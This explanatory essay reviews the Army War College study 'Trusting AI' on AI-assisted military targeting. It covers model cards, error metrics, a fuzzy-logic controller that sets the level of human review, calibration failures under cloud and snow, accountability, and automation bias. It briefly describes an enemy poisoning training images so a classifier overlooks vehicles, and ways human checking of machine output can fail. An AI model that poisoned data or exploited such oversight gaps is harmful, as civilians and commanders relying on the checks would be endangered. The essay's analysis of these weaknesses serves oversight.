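# "Trusting AI": the Army War College study of artificial intelligence and military professional knowledge

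## What the study examined and what it means by trust

*Trusting AI* (2023), by Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, is a 77-page study of how the US Army can rely on artificial intelligence when picking targets to destroy, and of what soldiers must know before anyone should accept that reliance. It came from the Strategic Studies Institute, the research institute of the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, where the Army educates its senior officers. The college announced on its *Strategic Insights* page in July 2026 that it had reorganised the institute. Pfaff now directs the college's Strategic Research and Assessment Department.

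C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel with a doctorate in philosophy, led the project. Christopher Lowrance, whose doctorate is in computer science and engineering, was chief autonomous systems engineer at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Bre Washburn came from military intelligence. Brett Carey, a specialist in countering weapons of mass destruction, had spent fifteen years in bomb disposal. Their conclusions are their own and are not Army policy.

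### Project Ridgway and the Scarlet Dragon exercises

The study grew out of a question that Lieutenant General Michael "Erik" Kurilla asked during an early round of the Scarlet Dragon exercises: "How do I trust this system?" Kurilla commanded the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army formation that can deploy anywhere in the world at short notice. In 2020 he directed it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps", as MeriTalk (2024) reported, and the corps began Scarlet Dragon that year. The series started with a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement, according to the U.S. Department of War in *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*.

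The system belonged to Project Ridgway, the corps's effort to bring commercial AI, data and imagery into its existing targeting process. The corps dealt directly with companies rather than wait for the Pentagon's slower purchasing offices to deliver something better. It also wanted to change its own habits, so the project covered organisational culture and workforce data literacy as well as data management and infrastructure. Pfaff and colleagues watched the project for two years.

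In *Building the Tech Coalition*, an independent case study of the same exercises, Probasco (2024) found that the corps could match the most efficient targeting cell of the Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than two thousand in the Iraq cell.

Army targeting is a cycle of four steps. In the *decide* step, the commander gives guidance, and the staff ranks the targets and matches weapons to them. In *detect*, sensors search the battlefield, and analysts identify and track what the sensors find. In *deliver*, the staff assigns an approved target to a weapon with just enough power to destroy it and sends the order to fire. In *assess*, observers work out whether the strike achieved its purpose and what other effects it had.

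AI was used mainly in the detect step, which has the most data to process. Without it, several intelligence specialists have to combine satellite images, intercepted signals and other readings by hand. An enemy is running the same cycle, so the side that finishes first has an advantage. Pfaff and colleagues also expected a large war to require strikes on thousands of targets a day. The practical difficulty is therefore to check the machine's output without adding back all the human labour it saves.

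### How a classifier learns, and why snow confuses it

The AI in the study is a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort objects into categories. Developers collect images of the vehicles they want to find. People mark the region of pixels that holds each vehicle and label it "tank" or "artillery piece". A training program then runs the images through a neural network (many layers of simple calculations) repeatedly, adjusting the network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels.

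The trained network produces one raw number per category for each new image. The softmax function then raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives each category a confidence score between zero and one, and the scores add up to one. An image might score 0.8 for "tank" and 0.2 for "artillery piece".

The network has learned only which patterns of pixels went with which label. Pfaff and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on images of tanks in deserts, which will probably fail to recognise a tank half covered in snow. Developers can address unfamiliar conditions by continuing to collect images and retrain the network, but they can't be sure when the collection is complete. The network's confidence scores must also add up to one, so when it sees a farm lorry that appears nowhere in the training images,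 it still divides its confidence among the military categories unless the developers included one for "none of these". An enemy can also cause errors deliberately, such as by tampering with the training images so that the model learns to overlook a whole class of vehicle.

### The Army as a profession

An engineer might respond to such errors by asking for more winter photographs. Pfaff and colleagues also ask how the errors affect the Army's standing as a profession. They draw their account of professions from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who characterised military expertise as the "management of violence"; the sociologist Andrew Abbott; and Don Snider and Richard Lacquement, who applied the idea to the modern Army.

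On this account, a profession holds specialised knowledge and uses it to serve society. Its members certify new ones, and a code of ethics requires them all to put the client's needs before their own. In return, society grants them a jurisdiction, an area of work in which they may act on their own judgment. For example, only doctors may prescribe drugs and perform surgery.

The arrangement depends on trust because clients cannot do the work themselves and cannot tell whether someone has done it well. They also seldom deal with a professional long enough to establish a record of reliability. They can instead rely on the belief that the profession binds its members to serve them. The Army's client is the American people and the government that represents them.

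The study divides the Army's professional expert knowledge into four kinds and, for three of them, offers a measure of success.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Military-technical | Making the force effective, here by finding targets and assigning weapons | How often targeting identifies a high-value target correctly, misses one, or names one wrongly |
| Human development | Recruiting, training, certifying and managing people | How well the Army spreads and sustains a capability and expands its expert knowledge |
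| Ethical | The norms that govern the use of force | Whether AI-enabled targeting does less harm than people working alone |
| Political-cultural | Relations with the government, the public and partners | None stated |

The technical measure is the only one a staff could record after an exercise. The ethical measure requires a figure for how much harm people do without AI, which is hard to get. The blank in the last row is awkward because the main risk the study identifies is losing the public's trust.

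### Who has to trust whom

The study uses "trust" to describe several relationships. A commander trusts a machine when it is effective, predictable and understandable. It is effective if it produces the intended result at least as well as people alone would, predictable if it does so consistently, and understandable if a person can follow the reasons for its actions. Pfaff and colleagues took predictability and understandability from a report by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

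Soldiers also have to trust one another. Army doctrine calls for shared confidence that commanders, subordinates and partners are competent and reliable, because commanders could not delegate decisions without it. AI increases the need for this confidence, because a commander who cannot judge a classifier has to trust the staff officer who says it is working. The public also has to trust the military to use AI in keeping with the public's interests and values.

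"Trusting AI" uses the example of a doctor who makes a diagnosis with AI to show how these relationships are connected. The patient must trust the doctor, trust that the doctor can assess the machine's performance, and trust that the machine works. If the doctor does not understand the machine, the patient's confidence in the doctor may no longer be justified, however good the doctor's intentions.

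Later evidence bears on the demand that machines be understandable. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes a study that found people were strongly averse to algorithmic advice in military decisions, especially where collateral damage was high. Features that explained the advice reduced this aversion and led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

That partly supports the study. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from trustworthiness, the properties that ought to produce it. The technical chapter of *Trusting AI* similarly treats trustworthiness as a property of the model and trust as something commanders can have too much or too little of. The more thoughtful evaluation is a better sign than the fall in aversion, which is a change in attitude, because a fluent explanation could in principle make officers comfortable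 with a poor classifier.

### From lost expertise to lost trust

The central argument goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and universities hold most of the expertise in AI, and some of what a model does is opaque to everybody.
2. So knowledge on which targeting depends lies outside the profession, or outside human reach altogether.
3. A profession that cannot get at critical knowledge gives up some of its autonomy and, as a result, some of its jurisdiction.
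4. As the profession gives up jurisdiction, its client's trust suffers.

The order of these losses varies within the study. In their published abstract, Pfaff and colleagues say that a profession loses jurisdiction first and then autonomy. Elsewhere in the study, the loss of trust comes first, and clients who stop trusting a profession take their business elsewhere or impose outside regulation. The idea is probably best read as a loop in which each loss contributes to the others.

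Companies clearly hold the engineering knowledge. At least 21 of them helped develop the Maven Smart System, the targeting software used in Scarlet Dragon, and people whom Probasco interviewed put the number as high as 70. But the corps kept a large role in the work. Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, its AI fires officer, set the goals for each 90-day round of development, and Kurilla judged progress by how efficient targeting became. In a case much like that of the snow-covered tank, soldiers who had not built the model noticed that an algorithm was doing worse when the weather shifted, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

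The study links opacity to outsourcing too quickly, because they are separate problems. A company that holds knowledge the Army lacks can take over some of the Army's work. When nobody can trace how a neural network reached its answer, no rival has the missing knowledge, so the Army doesn't lose work to a rival. It does lose the ability to explain and answer for the result. Anaesthetists face a similar problem. They use drugs whose workings are only partly understood, and they keep their professional standing because they know from trials and close monitoring what the drugs do.

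The argument that missing knowledge leads to lost autonomy therefore also has to assume that the profession can neither test nor refuse what it receives. The doctor example uses two different standards here. It first requires the doctor to be able to assess the machine's performance, then to "fully understand" it. Hardly anyone, including its makers, fully understands a large neural network, so the stricter standard would rule out nearly every use. The looser standard is achievable, and Pfaff and Lowrance lean towards it in the *Trusting AI* podcast. Pfaff remarks there that not everyone can become an AI engineer, so the Army has to work out what each person needs to know for the task at hand.

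Even the looser standard requires people who can meet it, and the corps's success is less reassuring on that point. Probasco credits a handful of leaders who each understood combat, AI and government contracting. A contractor, ECS Federal, managed how the other companies were hired and dropped. With O'Callaghan gone, the corps might have struggled to tell a good algorithm from a bad one, a problem close to the one Pfaff and colleagues fear.

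It is more doubtful that jurisdiction would follow. Pfaff and colleagues grant that the problem is "not entirely new", and they cite the Air Force, which hired contractors to fly reconnaissance drones when its own pilots were overworked. But flying reconnaissance is different from deciding to kill, and in Project Ridgway people still confirmed that each target was legitimate. The worry is that jurisdiction could become nominal, with officers keeping the formal power of approval but able only to endorse what a supplier's model proposes.

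The study offers the least evidence for the last step in its argument, the step to public trust. It does not measure what Americans think about who builds the Army's algorithms. Its own theory holds that the public cannot judge professional expertise, so it is unclear how people would notice that the expertise had moved outside the profession. They would notice a bombed hospital and a general who could not explain it. If trust fails that way, it depends on results and on someone answering for them, and relying on outside expertise damages trust only when it makes results or accountability worse.

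### What the observations can support

Pfaff and colleagues observed one unusually enthusiastic corps. They judged how ethically the system performed from three exercises. They took their technical account mostly from published papers and reports, but for a few points about the corps's process and staffing they cite e-mails from O'Callaghan, who had helped build the system he was describing. They did not compare a team using AI with a team working without it on the same targets. Their study provides good evidence of what officers found difficult, but much weaker evidence that meeting its conditions of trust improves targeting.

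Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, instead used a conjoint experiment, a survey that varies several features of a choice at once to estimate the effect of each. Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Technical, operational and oversight considerations together shaped their trust. This is consistent with the view that accuracy alone does not make a commander trust AI, although Lushenko asked about AI in strategic deliberations, not about finding tanks.

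Trust also depends on the kind of machine. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), which draws on four years of observing the corps, notes that an operator can check a classifier's answer against the sensor data. The operator has no such check for a system that proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy intends. Pfaff adds that a plan that fails may still have been the best one available.

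## How a commander is to check and supervise the system

To check a classifier, Pfaff and colleagues propose that the staff read about the model before using it, monitor the quality of its input data, and keep comparing its answers with those of human analysts. They also propose a fuzzy-logic controller to set how much of the model's output people inspect before a strike.

### The model card

A model card is a short standard document that states what a model does, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and where it should not be used. Officers should read it much as they would a soldier's service record. The study bases its version on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's list of characteristics of trustworthy AI, but omits privacy as irrelevant to targeting.

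The sample card describes an invented model that sorts tracked vehicles in satellite images into six classes, including main battle tanks, self-propelled howitzers and minelayers. Its developers used 15,000 labelled commercial images from 2000 to 2019. According to the card, these images include none of one adversary's newest tanks, and the model cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones. Performance drops quickly when the image is too coarse or the satellite views the ground at too slanted an angle. The model gives no answer when its confidence is below 45 percent, and it labels its answer "almost certainly" when its confidence is 95 percent or higher.

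A commander would want to know all of this, but the sample contains no error rates. According to the sample, the developers measured performance only by class of vehicle, not by lighting or image resolution, although the intended use covers "all biomes". An officer planning a winter operation could not tell from it whether the model works in snow, as it is supposed to.

A commander needs a separate error rate for each class. The study gives an example with 90 tanks and 10 artillery pieces. One model calls everything a tank, and another finds 80 of the tanks and all 10 artillery pieces. Both models are right 90% of the time, but they differ in recall, which is the share of the real members of a class that a model finds. For artillery, the first model's recall is 0% and the second's is 100%.

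| Model | Overall accuracy | Recall for tanks | Recall for artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything a tank | 90/100 = 90% | 90/90 = 100% | 0/10 = 0% |
| Finds 80 tanks and all the artillery | 90/100 = 90% | 80/90 = 89% | 10/10 = 100% |

If the commander most wants to destroy artillery, the model that calls everything a tank is useless, but its accuracy score doesn't show this. If the other model labels its ten missed tanks as artillery, half of its 20 artillery calls are wrong, so its precision for artillery, the share of those calls that are right, is only 50 percent. "Trusting AI" recommends reporting precision and recall, and the F1 score, which combines the two.

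Accuracy also depends on the mix of enemy equipment. Against 50 tanks and 50 artillery pieces, the model that calls everything a tank would drop to 50 percent accuracy. The other model, with the same recall as before, would rise to about 94 percent.

### The data dashboard and the overturn check

The data dashboard covers what goes into the model once it is in use. Like the dashboard of a car, it shows only whether the main readings are within acceptable limits. There are four:

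- Accuracy concerns where the data came from, how securely its owners hold it and whether anyone has tampered with it. Commercial suppliers may have little incentive to report a breach.
- Completeness means that no required field is blank and that the staff has all the available imagery of the area.
- Consistency requires standard formats and a statistical resemblance to the training data.
- Timeliness compares the age of the data with the commander's own standard for how fresh target information must be.

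The dashboard is most useful alongside the card. For example, if the card lists a drop in performance when the satellite's view is more than 25 percent away from straight down, and the next pass will exceed that, the staff can arrange another source of images beforehand. They don't need to understand neural networks to do this. Snow is a harder case because the study leaves the commander to decide how far the images can differ from the training data.

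Staffs must also review the model over time. Developers can test a model against labelled images, but images from the battlefield have no labels, so Pfaff and colleagues use the analysts' corrections as a substitute. If the model is well calibrated, its calls at 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time, so analysts can be expected to overturn about 20 percent of them. Staffs should investigate if the rate is very different.

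This check works only if the analysts judge independently. Suppose calls made at 80 percent confidence are right only 60 percent of the time, so 40 in every 100 are wrong. If the analysts defer to the machine often enough to miss half of those errors, they overturn 20 calls, as expected at 80 percent confidence, and the model passes. If they always deferred, they would overturn none, and a staff might conclude that the model is more accurate than its confidence scores suggest. One remedy would be to have some analysts label a sample of images without seeing the machine's answers.

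The overturn rate also leaves out every vehicle the model failed to detect. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff therefore want analysts to spot-check sensor data without cues from the AI.

### How the fuzzy-logic controller works

Satellites scanning the area around an enemy base might produce thousands of possible targets within seconds, and a queue would form if analysts had to inspect them all. Having analysts inspect only the targets that score below a single confidence threshold is a crude way to shorten the queue. Lowering the threshold leaves them less to inspect but lets more errors through.

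The study takes up an alternative that Lowrance and colleagues presented at a defence and sensing conference in Orlando in 2022. Their controller combines the classifier's confidence in a target with the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a dial. A commander might turn the dial down in a city full of civilians and up when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. Each input can be low, moderate or high, which gives nine combinations, with a rule for each. The rules require the most human involvement when confidence and tolerance are both low and the least when both are high.

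In fuzzy logic, an input can belong partly to two categories. A confidence of 80 percent might count as 0.85 high and 0.15 moderate, depending on how the designer defines the categories. Several rules then apply at once, and the controller averages their results.

Suppose confidence is 0.7 high and 0.3 moderate, while risk tolerance is 0.6 moderate and 0.4 low. Four rules apply. Each rule's weight is the product of its two memberships, and its contribution is that weight times its output. Outputs range from 0 for minimum human involvement to 1 for maximum. Lowrance and colleagues specify moderate involvement when both inputs are moderate; the other three outputs below are assumptions for illustration.

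| Confidence | Risk tolerance | Weight | Rule output | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.7) | Moderate (0.6) | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| High (0.7) | Low (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Moderate (0.3) | Moderate (0.6) | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Moderate (0.3) | Low (0.4) | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The contributions add up to 0.35. In the conference paper, a result below 0.25 means minimum involvement, above 0.75 means maximum, and anything in between means moderate, so this target gets moderate involvement. These cut-offs bring back some of the abruptness that fuzzy logic was supposed to remove, since 0.24 and 0.26 lead to different procedures.

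At maximum involvement, people lead every stage and verify what the AI contributes. At minimum involvement, AI carries out every stage up to the final authorisation. Moderate involvement is like the minimum, except that a person must step in if the target fails to meet either of two thresholds set by the commander. In the study's example, the thresholds are confidence above 95 percent and a likelihood of unintended harm below 5 percent. The target in the worked case would probably fail to meet the confidence threshold, so an analyst would inspect it.

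At all three levels of involvement, an officer makes the final decision to strike. This is a safeguard, but at minimum involvement that officer may be the first person to look at the target. At two thousand targets a day, one post staffed around the clock would have 43 seconds for each. Pfaff and colleagues recognize this bottleneck and suggest spreading the authority to approve strikes among several officers and headquarters.

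### When confidence is wrong

The controller reduces human checking as the model's confidence rises, so it relies on confidence falling when the input is unfamiliar. The study lists this drop as a mark of a dependable system. Suppose instead that snow on the vehicle in the worked case raises the confidence score until it counts as entirely high. With the same dial setting, the result falls from 0.35 to 0.20, which means minimum human involvement, and no analyst inspects the identification.

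The study's account of calibration cites *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. The paper also found an effective remedy called temperature scaling. Developers divide the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into confidence scores. They choose the constant that best fits a set of test images, so it may not suit images unlike those.

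Later research on satellite and aerial images gives good reason to worry that models will be overconfident when image quality is poor. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to images and tested 16 models, half of them pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery. At the third of five cloud levels, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, about four percentage points on clean images, exceeded 20 points for all but one model. Almost all the models were overconfident, and those pretrained on satellite and aerial imagery were worse on average. Temperature scaling, a standard method of correcting a model's confidence, made almost no difference.

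Lehmann and colleagues also tried something close to the controller's basic principle, setting aside the least confident tenth of the answers for a person to inspect. This improved the accuracy of the remaining answers on clean images, but the benefit disappeared under heavy corruption because many of the wrong answers were confident. Good calibration on clean images also did little to predict which models would stay well calibrated under cloud, so a model card based on clean images would be a poor guide to choosing a model.

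These were mostly pictures of landscapes, not armoured vehicles, and the cloud was artificial. The researchers also trained only a small final layer on top of each model, and retraining the whole model might have helped. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real changes, such as new locations and different medical scanners, across eight tasks. They found that retraining a large general-purpose model gave better calibration than starting from scratch. Combining several models helped further, which supports the War College study's suggestion of running more than one model at a time. But models that were better calibrated on unfamiliar images were often worse calibrated on familiar ones. The problem is shrinking but not solved. A training method in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) had lower calibration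 error than most of its rivals on artificially corrupted photographs.

The controller could also take an obvious additional input, a measure of how far an image differs from the training data. Lehmann and colleagues think signals from inside the network, as opposed to its stated confidence, are a promising way to detect unfamiliar images. They leave open whether such signals would improve calibration.

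The controller also conflicts with the rest of the study's routine. The sample model card requires a human operator to confirm or deny *every* identification, so a commander who set the controller to minimum involvement, which drops that step, would break the card's conditions. Minimum involvement also removes the reviews that the overturn check depends on. The unreviewed calls are mostly high-confidence ones, so the staff would have the least evidence about the answers it trusted most. Sending a random sample of these calls to analysts would fix this and take only a modest amount of time.

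### Speed and control

Pfaff and colleagues call the choice between speed and meaningful human control a "false dilemma" because people can improve a machine's output by working with it. Their example is financial fraud, where analysts keep updating the detection software as criminals adapt. However, those analysts improve the software between decisions rather than delaying each decision to inspect it, and the controller regulates that kind of delay.

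The claim is partly right. If the model's confidence scores are well calibrated, analysts can catch more errors in the same time by checking the least confident detections first. Suppose a model makes 800 detections at 95 percent confidence and 200 at 60 percent. About 40 of the first group and 80 of the second would be wrong. Analysts with time to inspect 200 detections, who catch every error they see, would find about 24 errors by picking at random and 80 by checking the least confident group.

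But 40 errors remain among the 800 confident calls, and finding them all would take another 800 inspections. Speed and control do compete then, and the commander uses the dial to trade one for the other. In the worked case, turning the dial from mostly moderate to entirely moderate lowers the result from 0.35 to 0.15, and the same image is no longer inspected. The study describes less supervision as faster but riskier. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff now writes that deciding faster and deciding better often compete.

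It is unknown how good a trade-off the controller offers. Lowrance and colleagues left experiments to future work, and no one seems to have published an account of a built or tested version. They also raised the possibility of replacing the written rules with a system that learns from how often people correct its decisions. That would make the quality of human review even more important, because uncritical approval could lead the system to reduce checking.

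### From reliability to fit

All of these tools depend on someone eventually being able to find out whether the machine was right. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff therefore uses them only for classifiers and looks for another standard for plans and predictions. Past success is a weak guide in a new situation, and a successful plan may have been based on a chance correlation.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as whether a vehicle is a tank, has a right answer that more data can help find, while a mystery, such as what an enemy commander will do, has no objectively correct solution. For mysteries, Pfaff proposes judging cognitive fit, meaning how well the combination of people, models and data suits the environment it works in.

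*Fighting with Data* opens with an example. Sensors detect armoured vehicles that are too spread out for a defence and too irregularly placed for an attack. A model flags the pattern. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a formation protecting something valuable such as air defences, and they look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either idea. Philosophers call this abduction, reasoning to the most plausible explanation available. Pfaff proposes 13 metrics for judging how well a system supports it:

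| Kind of fit | What it means for the vehicles | Proposed metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Whether the system shows the odd formation clearly and in context | Fidelity; efficiency and survivability; scalability and flexibility; anomaly and trend detection; uncertainty representation; intelligibility |
| Inferential | Whether people and machine produce good explanations of it | Plausibility; coherence; contextual fit; action-guiding value |
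| Output and adaptive | Whether the explanations lead to good decisions, and whether the staff and system revise them as evidence arrives | Output quality; feedback responsiveness; reassessment capacity |

The representational metrics are the easiest to measure. Engineers can record how much bandwidth a system uses, how strong a signal it emits that the enemy could detect, and how often its inputs fall outside its training data. Pfaff suggests an F1 score for detecting anomalies, though a staff could calculate one only if it later learned which anomalies the system had missed.

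Inferential fit depends much more on opinion. People would score plausibility by judging how well each rival explanation, including that nothing unusual is happening, accounts for the evidence. Pfaff sets no scale or passing mark, and concedes that action-guiding value may be subjective because it depends on how much risk the commander will accept. Two staffs could score the same evidence separately as a check. If their scores differed widely, they would be a poor measure of the system.

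Pfaff treats good decisions as evidence of good fit, but grants that nobody can fully assess a decision until it has been carried out. Even then, by his own argument, success may have been luck. He answers that a system needs only a "good-enough" fit, meaning a better fit than any competitor has. That is a sensible aim, but a staff can't measure how good the fit is in an enemy's headquarters.

"Cognitive resonance", a measure that Pfaff takes from Attila Márton Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, also carries some danger. It scores from 0 to 1 how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, so a system that only recommended what the commander already expected could score 1. Yet the model in Pfaff's example was useful because it flagged something that soldiers might have dismissed. Pfaff warns that judging machines by human experience can reinforce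 human biases, and a high resonance score could be a sign of that.

Pfaff would have staffs rescore every metric in each decision cycle and watch the trend. That amounts to a track record of the whole organisation, not just the model, so his revision extends the reliability approach more than it replaces it. Staffs can also check some predictions against events. If a system gives a 70 percent chance of an attack within two days, the staff will know in two days whether the attack came. Over many 70 percent forecasts, the staff can test whether about 70 percent came true.

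Plans are harder to check, because nobody sees how the rejected ones would have turned out. Exercises partly solve this problem. The people running an exercise know what the opposing force intends, and they can give the same situation to one staff with the AI and another without it. A scripted opponent is easier to predict than a real one, but this comparison would still be better evidence of fit than the scores a staff gives its own system.

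## Who answers for errors, and whether the machine does better than people

Even under close supervision, a classifier will sometimes label a civilian vehicle as a tank, and sometimes both the analyst and the approving officer will miss the mistake. Pfaff and colleagues argue that an army can justify using the system only if somebody answers for such errors and the system does no more harm than people working without it.

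### What a commander answers for

Criminal law usually holds people responsible for what they both intended and did. For war crimes, the study takes this rule from the Nuremberg trials, where the judges required a voluntary act, done in the knowledge that it was criminal, to convict someone.

Commanders faced a wider standard. They answered for crimes they ordered and for crimes by their troops that they should have known about and prevented. The second rule applied only if they were in a position to know and had authority over the offenders. But a general could not plead ignorance of reports that had reached his own headquarters. If he had never asked for full information, the judges treated that as a failure of duty.

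The standard suits troops who commit crimes but is harder to apply to a classifier. Software cannot intend anything, and an officer who takes care but fires on a bus by honest mistake has normally committed no war crime, so the commander had no crime to prevent.

Such accidents happened in war long before AI, and Pfaff and colleagues acknowledge that well-trained people also make mistakes that nobody can explain. But they think armies have a well-developed sense of responsibility for people's mistakes and nothing comparable for mistakes made by machines.

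### When everyone does their job

Suppose a well-calibrated model makes 1,000 detections at 95 percent confidence. About 50 will be wrong, as expected at that confidence level, even if the developers labelled their images carefully and the staff kept the data in order. If officers approve a strike on every detection, about 50 strikes will hit something other than the intended kind of target. The study calls this sort of situation an accountability gap, in which a system causes wrongful harm but no person's intention or action makes them answerable for it.

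Responsibility also spreads across many people. Developers choose the training images, officials buy the system, staffs maintain the data and operators act on the output, so each can plausibly blame someone else for an error.

Pfaff and colleagues fear that leaving the accountability gap open would damage the laws of war, because rules survive when people enforce them. If officers could escape blame whenever a machine was involved, they would have a reason to use machines more often and to blame them even for human mistakes. In time, armies might stop applying the rules to people too.

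Punishing commanders for every error would also lead them to avoid the system even when it could protect their soldiers, and developers would lose the operational data they need to improve it.

The dispute is partly about how much control a person must have. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that operators should fully understand the situation around a target, have time to deliberate and be able to call off the attack. "Trusting AI" argues in reply that ordinary warfare rarely meets this standard, since soldiers seldom have a full picture and cannot recall a bullet. That is a fair point about perfect knowledge, but a soldier aiming a rifle can usually see the target, whereas an officer approving a strike from a list may be relying on a label nobody else has checked.

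### Making commanders answer for risk

"Trusting AI" proposes holding commanders responsible for how much risk they accept and for whether their staffs keep the data fit for the place where they are fighting. The controller's dial would make the accepted risk an explicit setting.

This deals quite well with the 50 errors. The commander could have known that roughly 50 detections would be wrong, though not which ones. Accepting that number was a decision, and other officers can judge whether it was reasonable given the value of the targets and the number of civilians nearby.

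An investigator would need a record of the decision. On the study's sample model card, each detected object gets an identifying number that stays with it through the targeting process. The record includes the object's location, the time, the model's answer and confidence, and the analyst's approval or rejection. It does not include the commander's risk setting, even though the commander is supposed to answer for it. Adding the setting and the reasons for it would be easy.

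One objection is that this blames commanders for systems they cannot inspect. A company may own the algorithm, and few officers could understand it even if they had access to it. The commander could take the blame for a developer's mistake just because the commander is easier to identify.

Commanders already answer for things whose workings they cannot see, including how their soldiers think. They have to know how well their troops are trained and what those troops can do, but not how their brains work. Similarly, a commander can answer for using a model outside its stated limits, or for ignoring signs that it was failing, without having to explain its internal calculations.

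The reply works only if commanders receive accurate error rates for local conditions and are free to refuse the system. If a supplier hides that the system performs poorly in snow, or a higher headquarters orders a corps to use an untested model, much of the responsibility should move to that supplier or headquarters. The study does not explain how to divide it, nor does it clearly separate criminal guilt from professional penalties such as loss of command, which can reasonably follow from lesser failures.

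The proposal also doesn't fully close the gap in responsibility. A commander may choose a reasonable setting, keep the data in order and still kill the passengers on a bus. Punishing that commander would impose the excessive standard that Pfaff and colleagues reject. The Army could still investigate, compensate the families and change the system, but it would be taking institutional responsibility for an accident.

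### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The study cites the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense replaced that version with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) on 25 January 2023, just before the study came out. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The new directive bans no particular weapon, but it requires appropriate levels of human judgment. It also keeps the old requirement that commanders and operators use autonomous weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, according to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

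A duty of care fits the study's proposal, because it concerns how commanders use a weapon as well as what the weapon hits. Whether the directive covers Project Ridgway is less clear. Pfaff and colleagues think the directive's rules would also apply to decision-support software. But the think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that treating the software that finds and selects targets as a weapon system requires a new definition.

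The rule may have changed since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the 2023 version of the directive as the latest. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee also put rules on military AI into its draft defence bill for 2027. The rules would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That requirement would be hard to meet if officers had no time to examine the targets they approved. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans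 can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics raised a similar worry at a hearing in Washington in September.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

An officer's approval is a safeguard only if the officer is prepared to disagree with the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output even when one's own judgment or other evidence should raise doubt.

The study's main example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis air defence system could operate autonomously, but the crew had set it to its lowest level of autonomy. According to the study, the aircraft's path and radio signal suggested an airliner, but Aegis registered it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The crew, it says, trusted the system and fired.

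The case is weaker evidence of automation bias than this account suggests. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly and recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it was descending. On that evidence, a crew that expected an attack misread largely accurate data. The case still shows that keeping people in charge of firing does not ensure that they check the evidence well, especially when they have only minutes to decide.

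People may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its performance. The study cites research by Hyun-Ku Lee and Hangjung Zo on software that helped groups in the South Korean military make decisions. Institutional pressure, mature information technology and support from senior managers did more to build trust in the software than its performance did. The software was not for targeting, but the finding raises a concern about Project Ridgway. The commanding general was that system's leading champion, and a staff officer might have trusted it partly because he did.

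Lushenko provides some evidence on the other side. In the survey of war college officers, each respondent read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it from one to five. Nine features varied randomly across the descriptions, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilian casualties it caused and the soldiers it saved. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from zero to one and estimated how much each feature changed them.

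| Change in the description | Effect on trust, from 0 to 1 | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest risk to civilians instead of 0–2 casualties | −0.31 | −1.2 points |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 | −0.4 points |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.4 points |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 points |
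| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.2 points |

The officers did not trust AI automatically. Civilian casualties affected their trust more than precision did, though the size of that difference depends partly on how extreme the casualty figures were. Trust was almost the same under American regulation as under international regulation, so having some oversight seems to have mattered more than who provided it.

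The sample was small. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported nearly 100 usable responses, which yielded more than 800 ratings, and described them as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military. It presented the survey as evidence about the battlefield, whereas the 2026 paper applies it mainly to strategic decisions. The scenario, in which Army forces use a new technology against a powerful enemy, arguably fits the battlefield better.

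The survey also told officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians it would harm. A commander in battle has to estimate both, often when tired and under pressure. Officers who were sceptical on a questionnaire could still accept a wrong label from the machine during a fight.

Younger personnel may be less sceptical. Lushenko surveyed nearly 500 officer cadets in a follow-up and found that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. The cadets were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

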